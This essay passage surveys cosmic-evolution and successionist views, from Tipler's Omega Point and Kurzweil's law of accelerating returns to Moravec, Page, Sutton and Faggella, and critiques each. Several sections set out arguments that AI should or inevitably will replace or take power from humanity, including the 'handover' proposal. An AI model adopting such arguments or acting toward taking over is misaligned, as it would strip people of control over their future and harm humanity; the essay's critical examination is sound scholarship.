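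Tipler values the growth of civilisation above the survival of the human species. He argues that human brains have fixed limits, so if progress is endless, other minds must eventually overtake ours, and he guessed that the next stage would be information-processing machines. He calls our extinction "a logically necessary consequence of eternal progress" and says that only a racist value system would count it as an evil beyond the deaths of individuals. But endless progress requires only that something surpass us, and we could survive that, just as bacteria have outlasted a long succession of more complex organisms. Tipler's better reason for thinking we must die out is that no human body could withstand the heat of the universe's final collapse, but that has no bearing on what should happen in the next few billion years.

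Tipler has since applied his theory to AI. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, an interview with the science journalist Horgan (2024), Tipler said that superhuman AIs could exterminate humanity but that he was not worried, because they would know they could resurrect us and so would only be "putting us on ice". This argument can reassure only people who accept the entire theory, and for them it would excuse almost any killing.

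### The accelerating universe

Tipler's first testable prediction in 1989 was that the universe must be closed. In early 1998, two teams announced that distant exploding stars seemed to be racing away, pushed by an unknown repellent force, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Physicists call the cause dark energy. If its density stays constant, the universe will expand ever faster and never collapse. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that a civilisation in such a universe can only ever reach a finite volume, so it can process only a finite amount of information.

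Tipler replied that the acceleration must stop. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe*, he argued from unitarity, the rule of quantum mechanics that the state of a closed system at one time fixes its state at all other times, so that no information is lost. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes slowly evaporate and concluded that the information inside them disappears. If the universe lasted forever, black holes would have time to evaporate completely, which would violate unitarity. Tipler concluded that the universe must end before this happens, and that it can end only by collapsing.

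The argument fails if the radiation from a black hole carries the information out. Most physicists now think it does, and Hawking, who had argued otherwise, changed his mind in 2004. Tipler objects that other solutions need new laws of physics, whereas his needs only known ones. But he told Horgan that almost all the computation would take place when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and no experiment has tested any theory of gravity at that scale.

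By 2007 Tipler claimed to prove that life will survive, which in 1989 he had only assumed. He argues that a collapse without horizons would be infinitely improbable if nothing guided it. Since the second law of thermodynamics requires the universe to move toward more probable states, he infers that life must be there to guide it, and he calls its survival "one of the goals of the universe". But the same article cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that, on an Earthlike planet with one-celled organisms, the chance that intelligence will evolve is less than one in 10 to the power of a million, so Tipler's explanation depends on another extremely improbable event.

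Tipler answers that physics contains purpose at a deeper level. Under unitarity, a complete description of the future fixes the past as fully as the past fixes the future, and he concludes that "Teleology is reborn!" But being able to deduce one state from another does not make either of them a goal. The same deduction works between any two moments. Given a complete description of the world on Tuesday, physicists could in principle calculate what it was like on Monday, and nobody would say that Monday took place for the sake of Tuesday.

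Tipler also proposed a way to stop the acceleration. Hydrogen fusion releases only 0.7 per cent of the energy in matter, and he predicts that our descendants will learn to release all of it by reversing the process that created matter in the early universe. He believes that the excess of matter over antimatter causes the acceleration, so using up matter as fuel would also cancel the acceleration and save the universe. Our descendants could never travel further than about 10 billion light years, so other civilisations would have to do the same elsewhere, roughly one for each region of that size. Nobody has found any sign of these civilisations or a usable way to annihilate ordinary matter. Tipler concedes that the theory would be false if the acceleration went on for ever, and he told Horgan that failing to predict the acceleration had been "The worst mistake of my life!"

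The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing Tipler's popular book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) in *Nature*, called it a "masterpiece of pseudoscience", a phrase Clément Vidal quotes in *The Beginning and the End* (2013). Krauss wrote that to call a later book by Tipler nonsense would be "unfair to the concept of nonsense". Ellis and D. H. Coule raised a more useful objection, based on the Bekenstein bound, which physicists believe limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. They argued that as the universe shrinks to nothing, the information in it must also fall to zero, whereas Tipler's theory requires it to become infinite. Tipler answered in *Genesis* that this form of the bound applies only where there are horizons. Without them, he said, it would contradict the second law of thermodynamics long before the collapse reached energies at which known physics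 breaks down. Ellis and Coule's objection is therefore not decisive, but Tipler's answer assumes that life has already removed the horizons.

The physicist David Deutsch was more sympathetic. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he took the computational part of the theory seriously but rejected much of the theology. He later accepted that the accelerating expansion of the universe had ruled the theory out.

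### Could the universe still collapse?

Recent measurements suggest that dark energy may be changing. In 2025, data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, favored changing dark energy at a significance of 3.1σ when combined with data on the afterglow of the Big Bang, according to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026). If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3σ deviation about once in 370 trials. Physicists usually require 5σ before they claim a discovery. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined these data with six years of observations from another survey and found 3.0σ, or between 2.3σ and 3.2σ if they left out one kind of evidence. They call this a "weak preference". New analyses of supernovae have reduced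 the conflict with a constant dark energy, according to *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026).

Even if dark energy is fading, the universe need not collapse. It will keep expanding if dark energy strengthens again or levels off just above zero, and will collapse only if dark energy's density becomes negative enough. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted a model in which the density does become negative enough, so that expansion stops in about 11 billion years and the universe ends in a crunch about 20 billion years from now. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, used a different model and found a 93.8 per cent probability of eventual collapse. That figure assumes the model is correct and depends on the starting assumptions about its parameters, and the best-fitting version of the model does not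 collapse. In *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), Schilling describes a crunch as a "remote possibility".

These results reopen the question of whether the universe will collapse, but they do little to support Tipler's theory. Both models assume a flat universe, and in the simplest flat universe space is infinite, so light could never travel all the way round it. They also collapse because the underlying energy of empty space is negative, and Tipler's reply to the 1998 discovery explicitly ruled out such universes. Barrow, Tipler's former co-author, later argued with Sigbjørn Hervik that life could process unlimited information even without a collapse, by exploiting slight unevenness in an expanding universe (*Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*).

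### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information resides. Unlike Tipler's account, his requires neither a collapse of the universe nor an infinite computation. Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, uses the six epochs as a framework for comparing Kurzweil with Teilhard.

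1. *Physics and chemistry.* Information resides in the structure of atoms and molecules.
2. *Biology.* DNA stores it and passes it on.
3. *Brains.* Animals hold information about the world in patterns of nerve cells.
4. *Technology.* Humans put it into tools, and eventually into hardware and software.
5. *The merger of technology and human intelligence.* This begins with what Kurzweil calls the singularity.
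6. *The universe wakes up.* Intelligence spreads from Earth and fills the matter and energy around it.

*Theologies of Information* (Wiley, 2017) reports that Kurzweil expects intelligence in the sixth epoch to expand at close to the speed of light, or faster if there is a way around that limit. Kurzweil writes that evolution moves "inexorably toward our conception of God", becoming more intelligent, beautiful and loving, though it never quite reaches that conception.

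The first four epochs did occur in that order, at least on Earth. But the list follows only the line that led to humans and their machines, and most matter never left the first epoch. The discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, which weakened Tipler's theory, also limits the sixth epoch. If the expansion keeps accelerating, most galaxies are already permanently out of reach, so at best one region would wake up. Huxley used a similar phrase figuratively, but Kurzweil expects machines to make it literally true across an enormous volume of space. He also expects more love to result, but doesn't explain why multiplying intelligence should produce it.

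Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who made it well known in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Physicists use the same word for a point at which their equations break down. Vinge argued that if people built machines more intelligent than themselves, those machines could design still better ones, and change would become too fast for humans to foresee. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

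### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument for a rapid transition is what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay of that name. Its simplest form has two assumptions. Let V be computing power and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = *a*W. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/d*t* = *b*V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

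dW/d*t* = *ab*W, and therefore W = W₀e^(*abt*).

Knowledge grows exponentially, which means that it always takes the same time to double, and computing power grows with it.

Kurzweil then adds resources. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, so let spending N also grow exponentially, as N₀e^(*ct*). If knowledge now grows in proportion to both spending and computing power, then

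dW/d*t* = *b*NV = *ab*N₀e^(*ct*)W, and therefore ln W = constant + (*ab*N₀/*c*)e^(*ct*).

Knowledge grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Suppose spending doubles every ten years and knowledge at first doubles every eight. After ten years, knowledge will be doubling about every four years, and after twenty, about every two. As evidence, Kurzweil cited his estimate that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century and every year by its end, through five successive technologies from mechanical calculators to microchips.

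The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the first assumption. If computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, because later discoveries were harder to make or less useful, W in the first model would grow with the square of time, far slower than exponentially. If computing power grew with the square of knowledge, W would become infinite on a definite date. We can't tell from the idea of evolution which assumption is right.

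There is also evidence against the second model. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. On Kurzweil's second equation, that increase should have made growth far faster, but density kept doubling at roughly the same rate. The additional researchers were only making up for the greater difficulty of the work. AI that does research could change this by adding effort much faster than universities can train people, but only if the effort grew faster than the difficulty.

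### A straight line through all of history

The law concerns people who design computers, but Kurzweil wants it to cover evolution as a whole. He supports this with a chart of milestones from the first cells through mammals, primates, speech, farming and printing to the personal computer. The chart plots how long ago each event occurred against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as a single acceleration that began in biology and continues in technology.

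Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose collection of milestones Kurzweil had used, disputed this reading in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). Modis stressed that someone has to judge which events count as milestones, and that this judgement helps produce the line. He also argued that natural growth usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

The choice of axes produces part of the pattern. On a list that ends today, the gap between one event and the next cannot be longer than the time since the first event. The successor to an event of fifty years ago must have come within fifty years, so recent gaps have to be short. Early gaps are long because the list-makers leave so much out. They cover hundreds of millions of years of microbial evolution in a line or two but list the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separately. A similar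 list drawn up in 1900 could have shown history speeding up toward 1900.

To answer the charge that he had chosen events to suit himself, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopaedias and museums, and found much the same trend in all of them. This shows that he had not, but the compilers were all recent humans who knew more about recent human affairs, so their agreement cannot remove a bias they shared. The early milestones also follow our own ancestry, from mammals to primates to apes. There is no reason to expect milestones in the ancestry of oak trees to come faster in the last century. Huxley had already explained that culture changes faster than genes. To add to this, the chart would have to show that both obey the same law, which it cannot do.

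### The dates

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a date most AI researchers then thought far too early. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test, with two-hour interviews, by that year. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that a language model had already passed an easier version. In five-minute conversations, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

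By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations and completing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do not yet match people at everything, and forecasters still differ by decades about when they will. But Kurzweil's date of 2029 has become an ordinary forecast, and some experts expect it sooner, so people were wrong to dismiss it as fantasy.

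His other date, 2045, is harder to assess. *The Singularity Is Near* sets the singularity in that year. He expects machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful by then than all human intelligence was when he wrote the book. He got the billionfold figure by extrapolating the price of computing, but calculations per second are at best a rough guide to intelligence. If AI soon takes over most AI research, the kind of transformation he described could come well before 2045.

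The merger of people and technology that Kurzweil predicted for his fifth epoch has not accompanied advances in AI. He expected microscopic robots to link brains to computers in the 2030s. In 2026, AI runs in data centres, separate from its users, and only a small number of patients have brain implants. Superhuman AI could therefore arrive when Kurzweil predicted without people merging with it.

Kurzweil could be right about the dates even if he is wrong about the epochs. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 depends on computers continuing to improve and researchers continuing to find uses for the extra power, not on a law that also governs bacteria or a universe that will eventually wake up. Vinge made much the same forecast without a cosmic story, and he listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results.

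## The case for AI as humanity's successor: Moravec, de Garis, Page, Sutton and Faggella

Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and so share in whatever came next. Other technologists have expected machines to continue without us, and some think we should welcome this. Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of mind. Some successionists set conditions, for example that the successor must be conscious, inherit something from us or take over only with our consent, while others would accept any successor that prevails.

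Someone can predict that machines will take over without wanting them to. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued in a newspaper letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day rule the Earth. He concluded that people should destroy them all, though it is unclear how serious he was.

### Moravec's mind children

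Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made much the same forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) and welcomed it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that our genes, after four billion years of competition, have "finally outsmarted themselves". Genes built brains because brains helped them spread, and brains then produced culture, which people pass on by teaching rather than through their genes. But culture still depends on people, who learn slowly and die after some decades. Once machines can store culture, add to it and build better machines, it will no longer depend on us. Moravec took his model from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first organisms were clay crystals, and that carbon compounds began as useful additions to the clay, became able to copy themselves, and then did without it. Moravec compared human bodies to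 the clay, which culture will eventually do without.

Moravec also estimated when this would happen. He reckoned that the retina does the equivalent of about a billion calculations per second, and the whole brain about ten thousand times as many. He expected a supercomputer to reach the brain's speed by 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030. The hardware arrived early in both cases, but the first supercomputers that fast could not hold a conversation, because researchers still had to find out how to use the power.

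Moravec welcomes the change because the machines would be our children. They would work for us for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while we, like aged parents, "silently fade away". But calling the machines our children does not make the loss of humanity any smaller. Parents grow old whether or not they have children, whereas a species has no natural lifespan. If humanity faded away because machines had taken its land and energy, the machines would have caused the loss, as the sapling in Hume's example killed the oak.

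Moravec did offer people a way to join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer, simulates each layer in a computer, and removes the tissue once the simulation matches it. The patient stays awake throughout and ends up in the machine. Moravec thought this would preserve the person, because he saw a person as a pattern of activity rather than the matter that carries it. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, objects that a self, unlike a program, cannot be copied. Tipler's simulations of the dead faced the same difficulty. The objection does not settle whether the person survives if there is only ever one copy, and philosophers still disagree about that case.

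The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* calls writers who promote such a future "extinctionists". It finds two arguments in their work: that evolution requires the end of biological humanity, and that if we do not build our replacements, somebody else will. The first argument misreads Darwin, because natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, and an organism that worked to replace its own kind with something unrelated would fail by that standard. The second argument explains why rivals might race, but it gives them equal reason to agree to stop.

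### De Garis's war over the machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains from evolving circuits, expected people to go to war over whether to build their successors. *The Artilect War* (2005) is about "artilects", or artificial intellects, which he thought might become trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than humans. His Cosmists, named after the cosmos, want to build artilects and regard the task almost as a religion. His Terrans want to ban them, because an artilect might kill us with as little thought as we give to swatting a mosquito. His Cyborgists hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The Russian cosmist Fedorov would probably have sided with the Terrans despite the similar name, because he wanted nobody left behind.

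De Garis thought a compromise unlikely because the Terrans could win only before the first artilects existed. They would have to strike early, and the Cosmists would know this and arm themselves. He expected a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons to kill billions. He offered the book as a warning and admitted that he was torn, but he leaned towards the Cosmists. He had told *The New York Times Magazine* in 1999 that human beings should not stand in the way of "a higher form of evolution".

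De Garis was unusually frank about what humanity might lose, and he took the Terrans seriously. But he measured "higher" by intelligence, and few people think that a brilliant adult's life is worth more than a slow child's. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers which theories would give some future beings a greater moral claim than ours. A theory that bases moral standing on pleasure might give greater weight to a machine capable of vastly more happiness than we are. A theory based on rationality might do the same for a machine with far greater powers of reason. Other theories base moral standing on the capacity to flourish in activities such as close friendship, which raw intelligence does not guarantee. A being with a stronger claim than ours might deserve the last dose of a medicine, but it would not have a right to everything, because we would still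 have claims of our own.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The most famous argument about succession took place at a party in California's Napa Valley. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life. Elon Musk asked how Page could be sure that it would not destroy everything people care about, and Page called him "speciesist". The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the exchange in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), dates it to 2015. A Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* dates it to 2017, perhaps through confusion with the book's publication year, and Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013.

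Critics usually quote the sentence that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This is Tegmark's summary of Page's position, although Torres presents it as Page's own words. Page does not seem to have defended the view in print. According to Tegmark, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if we let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them.

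"Speciesism" is a term from the animal-rights movement for giving a creature's interests less weight merely because of its species. Page was right that if a machine can suffer, it would be just as arbitrary to ignore its suffering because it is made of silicon. But considering a machine's interests alongside ours doesn't oblige us to let it replace us, just as treating foreigners as equals doesn't oblige us to welcome an invasion. The essay on Slashdot reports that Page also wanted to let "the best minds win", and it compares this to "might makes right". The minds that win under given conditions need not be good ones, which is the same objection T. H. Huxley had made to "survival of the fittest".

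The writer Ruxandra Teslo says in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that Musk first became interested in AI as a way of fighting Page's successionism. By October 2026 he sounded closer to Page's view. In a post reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do. Musk did not say that machines should replace us, as many readers took him to mean, but his comparison gives humanity no further role.

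The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis uses the same image in "The Silicon Man", which Teslo quotes, and adds that "man evolved to mine the silicon." But a programmer writes a bootloader in order to start something else, whereas nobody designed humans. Our hands and brains evolved because they helped our ancestors raise children, hundreds of thousands of years before anyone had a use for pure silicon. People can decide to make machines their purpose, but they cannot find that purpose in how they evolved.

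### Sutton's forecast and Sutton's welcome

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and he received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. In a 2023 talk he said that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. He gave his fullest argument, which has four premises, in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

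1. No government or organisation can give humanity a single point of view and enforce it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable.

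The first premise is true, but it does not rule out agreement on particular limits. In 1987 governments with no common ruler agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have largely done so. AI gives its owners a greater advantage than those chemicals did, so a limit on AI would be harder to keep. The second premise may not be necessary, because engineers already build powerful systems they cannot fully explain. The third has become easy to believe now that AI outdoes experts in one field after another.

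The fourth is more doubtful. Intelligence helps explain why humans have power over gorillas, but among humans the link between intelligence and power is loose. Heads of state are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries, and the physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. Laws, property and armed force do much to determine who holds power, and people can use them to keep a very intelligent AI in an advisory role. They may fail, especially if companies and armies benefit from letting AI make decisions, but human choices will then have helped bring about succession.

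Even if all four premises hold, humanity need not die out. Augmented humans might hold the power, or ordinary humans might survive without it. Sutton allows for both good and bad outcomes, and he is uncertain about the timing. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

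Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession come from a separate story about the history of the universe. He asks Patel to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". In his account, the universe began with dust. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designed minds would know how they work, so they could alter themselves and design others. Sutton counts the shift to design as one of the four great stages of the universe and says we should be proud of it. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of another talk, he calls AI the universe's "inevitable next big step" and recommends embracing it "with courage,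 pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton's story and his forecast do not support each other. Someone could accept all four of the forecast's premises and dread the result, or admire designed minds and doubt that they will ever hold power. Sutton connects the two with the word "next", which can simply mean that something comes later but easily suggests that it also ranks higher.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also used the phrase "the point of view of the Universe" to argue for impartiality. He held that, from that point of view, the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other. The good of whoever comes last would therefore get no extra weight, and the good of the people whom machines displaced would count in full.

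Today's AI does not fit the story especially well either. Engineers design the learning procedure, but the finished system's abilities come from training, and nobody fully understands them. Sutton encouraged this approach in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which argues that AI advances when researchers stop building in their own knowledge and rely on general methods that use more computation. By his own distinction, minds made this way still have something in common with children, whom we produce without understanding them. Future systems might understand themselves better, but the great transition he describes would then still be in the future.

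Patel accepted Sutton's forecast but did not share his enthusiasm for it. When Sutton said that we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was on offer. Patel proposed giving AI robust values such as honesty, as parents try to do for their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that we might teach general principles. He added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

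This condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and they cannot refuse what is inevitable. Perhaps Sutton means that individuals should be free to decide how they live with AI, though nobody can decide the general outcome. But a person who wanted nothing to do with AI would still have to live in the world it ran. The essay on Slashdot records a less cautious answer. When its author asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said there is nothing "sacred about human DNA". He said that wiping us out would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but did not say how anyone would find out whether we were.

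Sutton also argues that it would be wrong to keep powerful AIs as slaves. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton suggested that we might treat some AIs, though not systems such as self-driving cars, more as citizens than as tools. This may be right, but sharing power with AIs as fellow citizens is different from letting them take over as our successors. In the same discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that there are virtually no recorded cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. One such case is the moa, a group of giant flightless birds that New Zealand's first settlers wiped out within about two centuries without needing to hate them.

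### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosts a podcast and has organised symposia about what should come after humanity. He wants AI to take over only if it is a worthy successor. Torres quotes him defining this as a posthuman mind so capable and morally valuable that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, run the government and decide the future of life. Faggella considers creating such a being the only ultimate moral aim of artificial general intelligence.

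His first well-known symposium took place in San Francisco in June 2025 and drew about 100 guests, according to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts. There he said that a worthy successor must have consciousness and autopoiesis (literally "self-making"), by which he means the ability to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience. He also warned that the present race to build AI is reckless. In January 2026 he discussed two such traits again with the journalist Robert Wright, in *AI After Us* (2026). Elsewhere he speaks of "potentia", Spinoza's term for the powers by which a living thing keeps itself going. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) rejects this view, though he once believed something similar. He takes Faggella to mean that we have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside.

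Faggella's definition is hard to dispute because a machine is a worthy successor only if you would gladly prefer it. The disagreement is over whether any real machine would qualify and whose preference counts. The definition does not settle the second question, and a guest at the symposium and a farmer in Bolivia may differ about handing over the government.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Samuel attended for Vox on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming, since this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

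In his own talk, Faggella compared consciousness, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it at present. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have experiences and forms of value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly. But one torch can light another without going out, so the comparison supports creating conscious AI, if we can, without implying that humanity should end. Teilhard would have rejected the comparison for a different reason, because he saw each person as the flame itself rather than the torch that carries it.

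Samuel objects that value is "always value to someone", not value from some cosmic vantage point, and that we are valuable to us. This is a good answer to anyone who wants humanity to make way for the sake of the universe, because nothing is valuable to the universe. It is less effective against Faggella, who requires the successor to be conscious, because a conscious successor's life would have value to the successor itself. Faggella still has to explain why that should outweigh the value of our lives to us.

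Requiring consciousness also creates a practical problem, because no one knows how to test a machine for it. A system trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. At the San Francisco event, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that if we build AI without understanding consciousness, we may either enslave something that can suffer or trust something that cannot. The second mistake would be harder to correct. People could later free an AI they had wrongly treated as a tool, though this would not undo its suffering. A world handed over to machines with no inner life might never contain a conscious being again. A successionist can reply that scientists may one day solve the problem, but that would be a reason to wait until they do.

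Others set different conditions, or hardly any. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel over drinks after the New York symposium that it would be all right if no humans survived, since AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. This is a weak condition, because a library would almost meet it. The effective accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, who argues from thermodynamics, says that his movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”* of Faggella's podcast, wants the successor to be a wiser civilisation, not a single AI. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would consider an artificial successor only as a last resort, if something like an incurable virus had brought humanity to the brink of extinction, because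 they hold that humans have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them.

### Making room, and the charge of eugenics

Successionists who want AI to replace humanity, rather than coexist with it, need an argument that there is no room for both. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, argues that resources are finite and that those keeping a human alive might instead support artificial creatures with better lives. Once that becomes true, he says, the kind thing to do is to choose artificial children over natural ones, and so to "engineer our extinction".

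Shiller thus proposes to replace humans by changing who has children, whereas Tsiolkovsky's advanced beings would kill the creatures they replace. But like Tsiolkovsky, he compares totals of well-being, and he gives little weight to people's wish to have a family. His premise about resources also weakens if the artificial creatures can leave the planet. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation able to collect the rest could leave the whole Earth to humans and give up almost no energy.

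Torres calls such proposals "digital eugenics" and "pro-extinctionism". Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, but Torres argues that digital eugenicists want a new kind of being to replace the whole species. Torres also distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. People who count our posthuman descendants as "humanity" can say they oppose human extinction even if they object only to final extinction.

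The distinction is useful because a technologist who promises to protect humanity's future may mean to prevent only one kind of extinction. The charge of eugenics is partly fair. Successionists do rank kinds of beings by worth, and at the New York drinks a biologist told Samuel that only a select group of people would make it through the coming merger with AI. But most people remember eugenics as the state sterilising people against their will, and nothing Sutton or Faggella says in these debates resembles that. The term suits Julian Huxley better, since he wanted to influence who had children. Torres also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would trade humanity for superintelligences that care about one another and have fun, if that were the only way to get them and a reliable one. Yudkowsky is best known for warning that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he wants governments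 to stop its development.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres separates people who want entirely new AIs to replace us from those who want to become posthuman themselves. Some in the second group say that ordinary humans could live alongside the posthumans. Torres finds this totally implausible, because we would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources they wanted. The amount of sunlight we need suggests that we would use very little of those resources. Whether the posthumans would leave us even that much depends on whether they cared about us, so people who hope for coexistence have a strong reason to work on what the successors will value.

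### Remaining human

Leo XIV gives a religious answer in *Magnifica Humanitas*. With human dignity under threat from new forms of dehumanisation, he writes, "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". According to Sanz de la Fuente, in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente*, the encyclical also holds that AI only imitates some of our skills and has no feelings or experiences. If so, no AI of this kind could be a worthy successor even by Faggella's standard. The encyclical's case also rests on the Catholic teaching that every person has a dignity that comes from God and does not vary with ability, so a more capable being could not cancel it. This will not persuade people who do not believe in God, although many of them also think that a person's worth doesn't depend on talent. Sanz de la Fuente draws on the encyclical but still argues, cautiously, for using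 AI to enhance humanity and even to generate a posthuman species.

Samuel thinks a duty to remain human is not enough to guide us, because humans have always changed. Farming changed our diet, which reshaped our jaws. She turned to Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, who calls the defence of a fixed human nature "the naive version of humanism". Vallor's own objection to successionism is about how people compare themselves with machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she argues that calling AI "superhuman" erases what is most important about being human. A machine that writes reports faster than any clerk is superhuman only if a human being is just a device for completing tasks. People also love, hope and care what happens to one another, and nobody has shown that a faster machine does any of this, let alone does it better.

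In an interview reposted as *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), Vallor sees a danger in the wish to leap past present troubles into a transformed future. She would start with the structural causes of scarcity, and she thinks people should be able to find that work exciting. Samuel replied that people have a persistent hunger for stories of transcendence. Vallor agreed, but expected people whose basic needs are met to find their own ways to satisfy it. Her approach does postpone the question of what humans should become, as successionists could object, but it would also leave that question to far more people, who would be in a better position to answer it.

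### How common the view is

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome replacement. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft, says in the essay on Slashdot that he often hears such talk at researchers' dinners and parties. He has met people who think parents become too committed to the human species. He believes few people hold the view, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence".

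A milder and more widespread position is "handover", in which humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. A 2026 essay published by the research group Forethought makes a case for handing over to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophical thought. It argues that permanently fixing anything close to our present values would probably lose almost all the value the future could contain. It also considers the objection that handover would disenfranchise humans. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of people in the AI safety community support handover. The estimate is one observer's impression, not a poll result, and supporting handover does not mean supporting human extinction.

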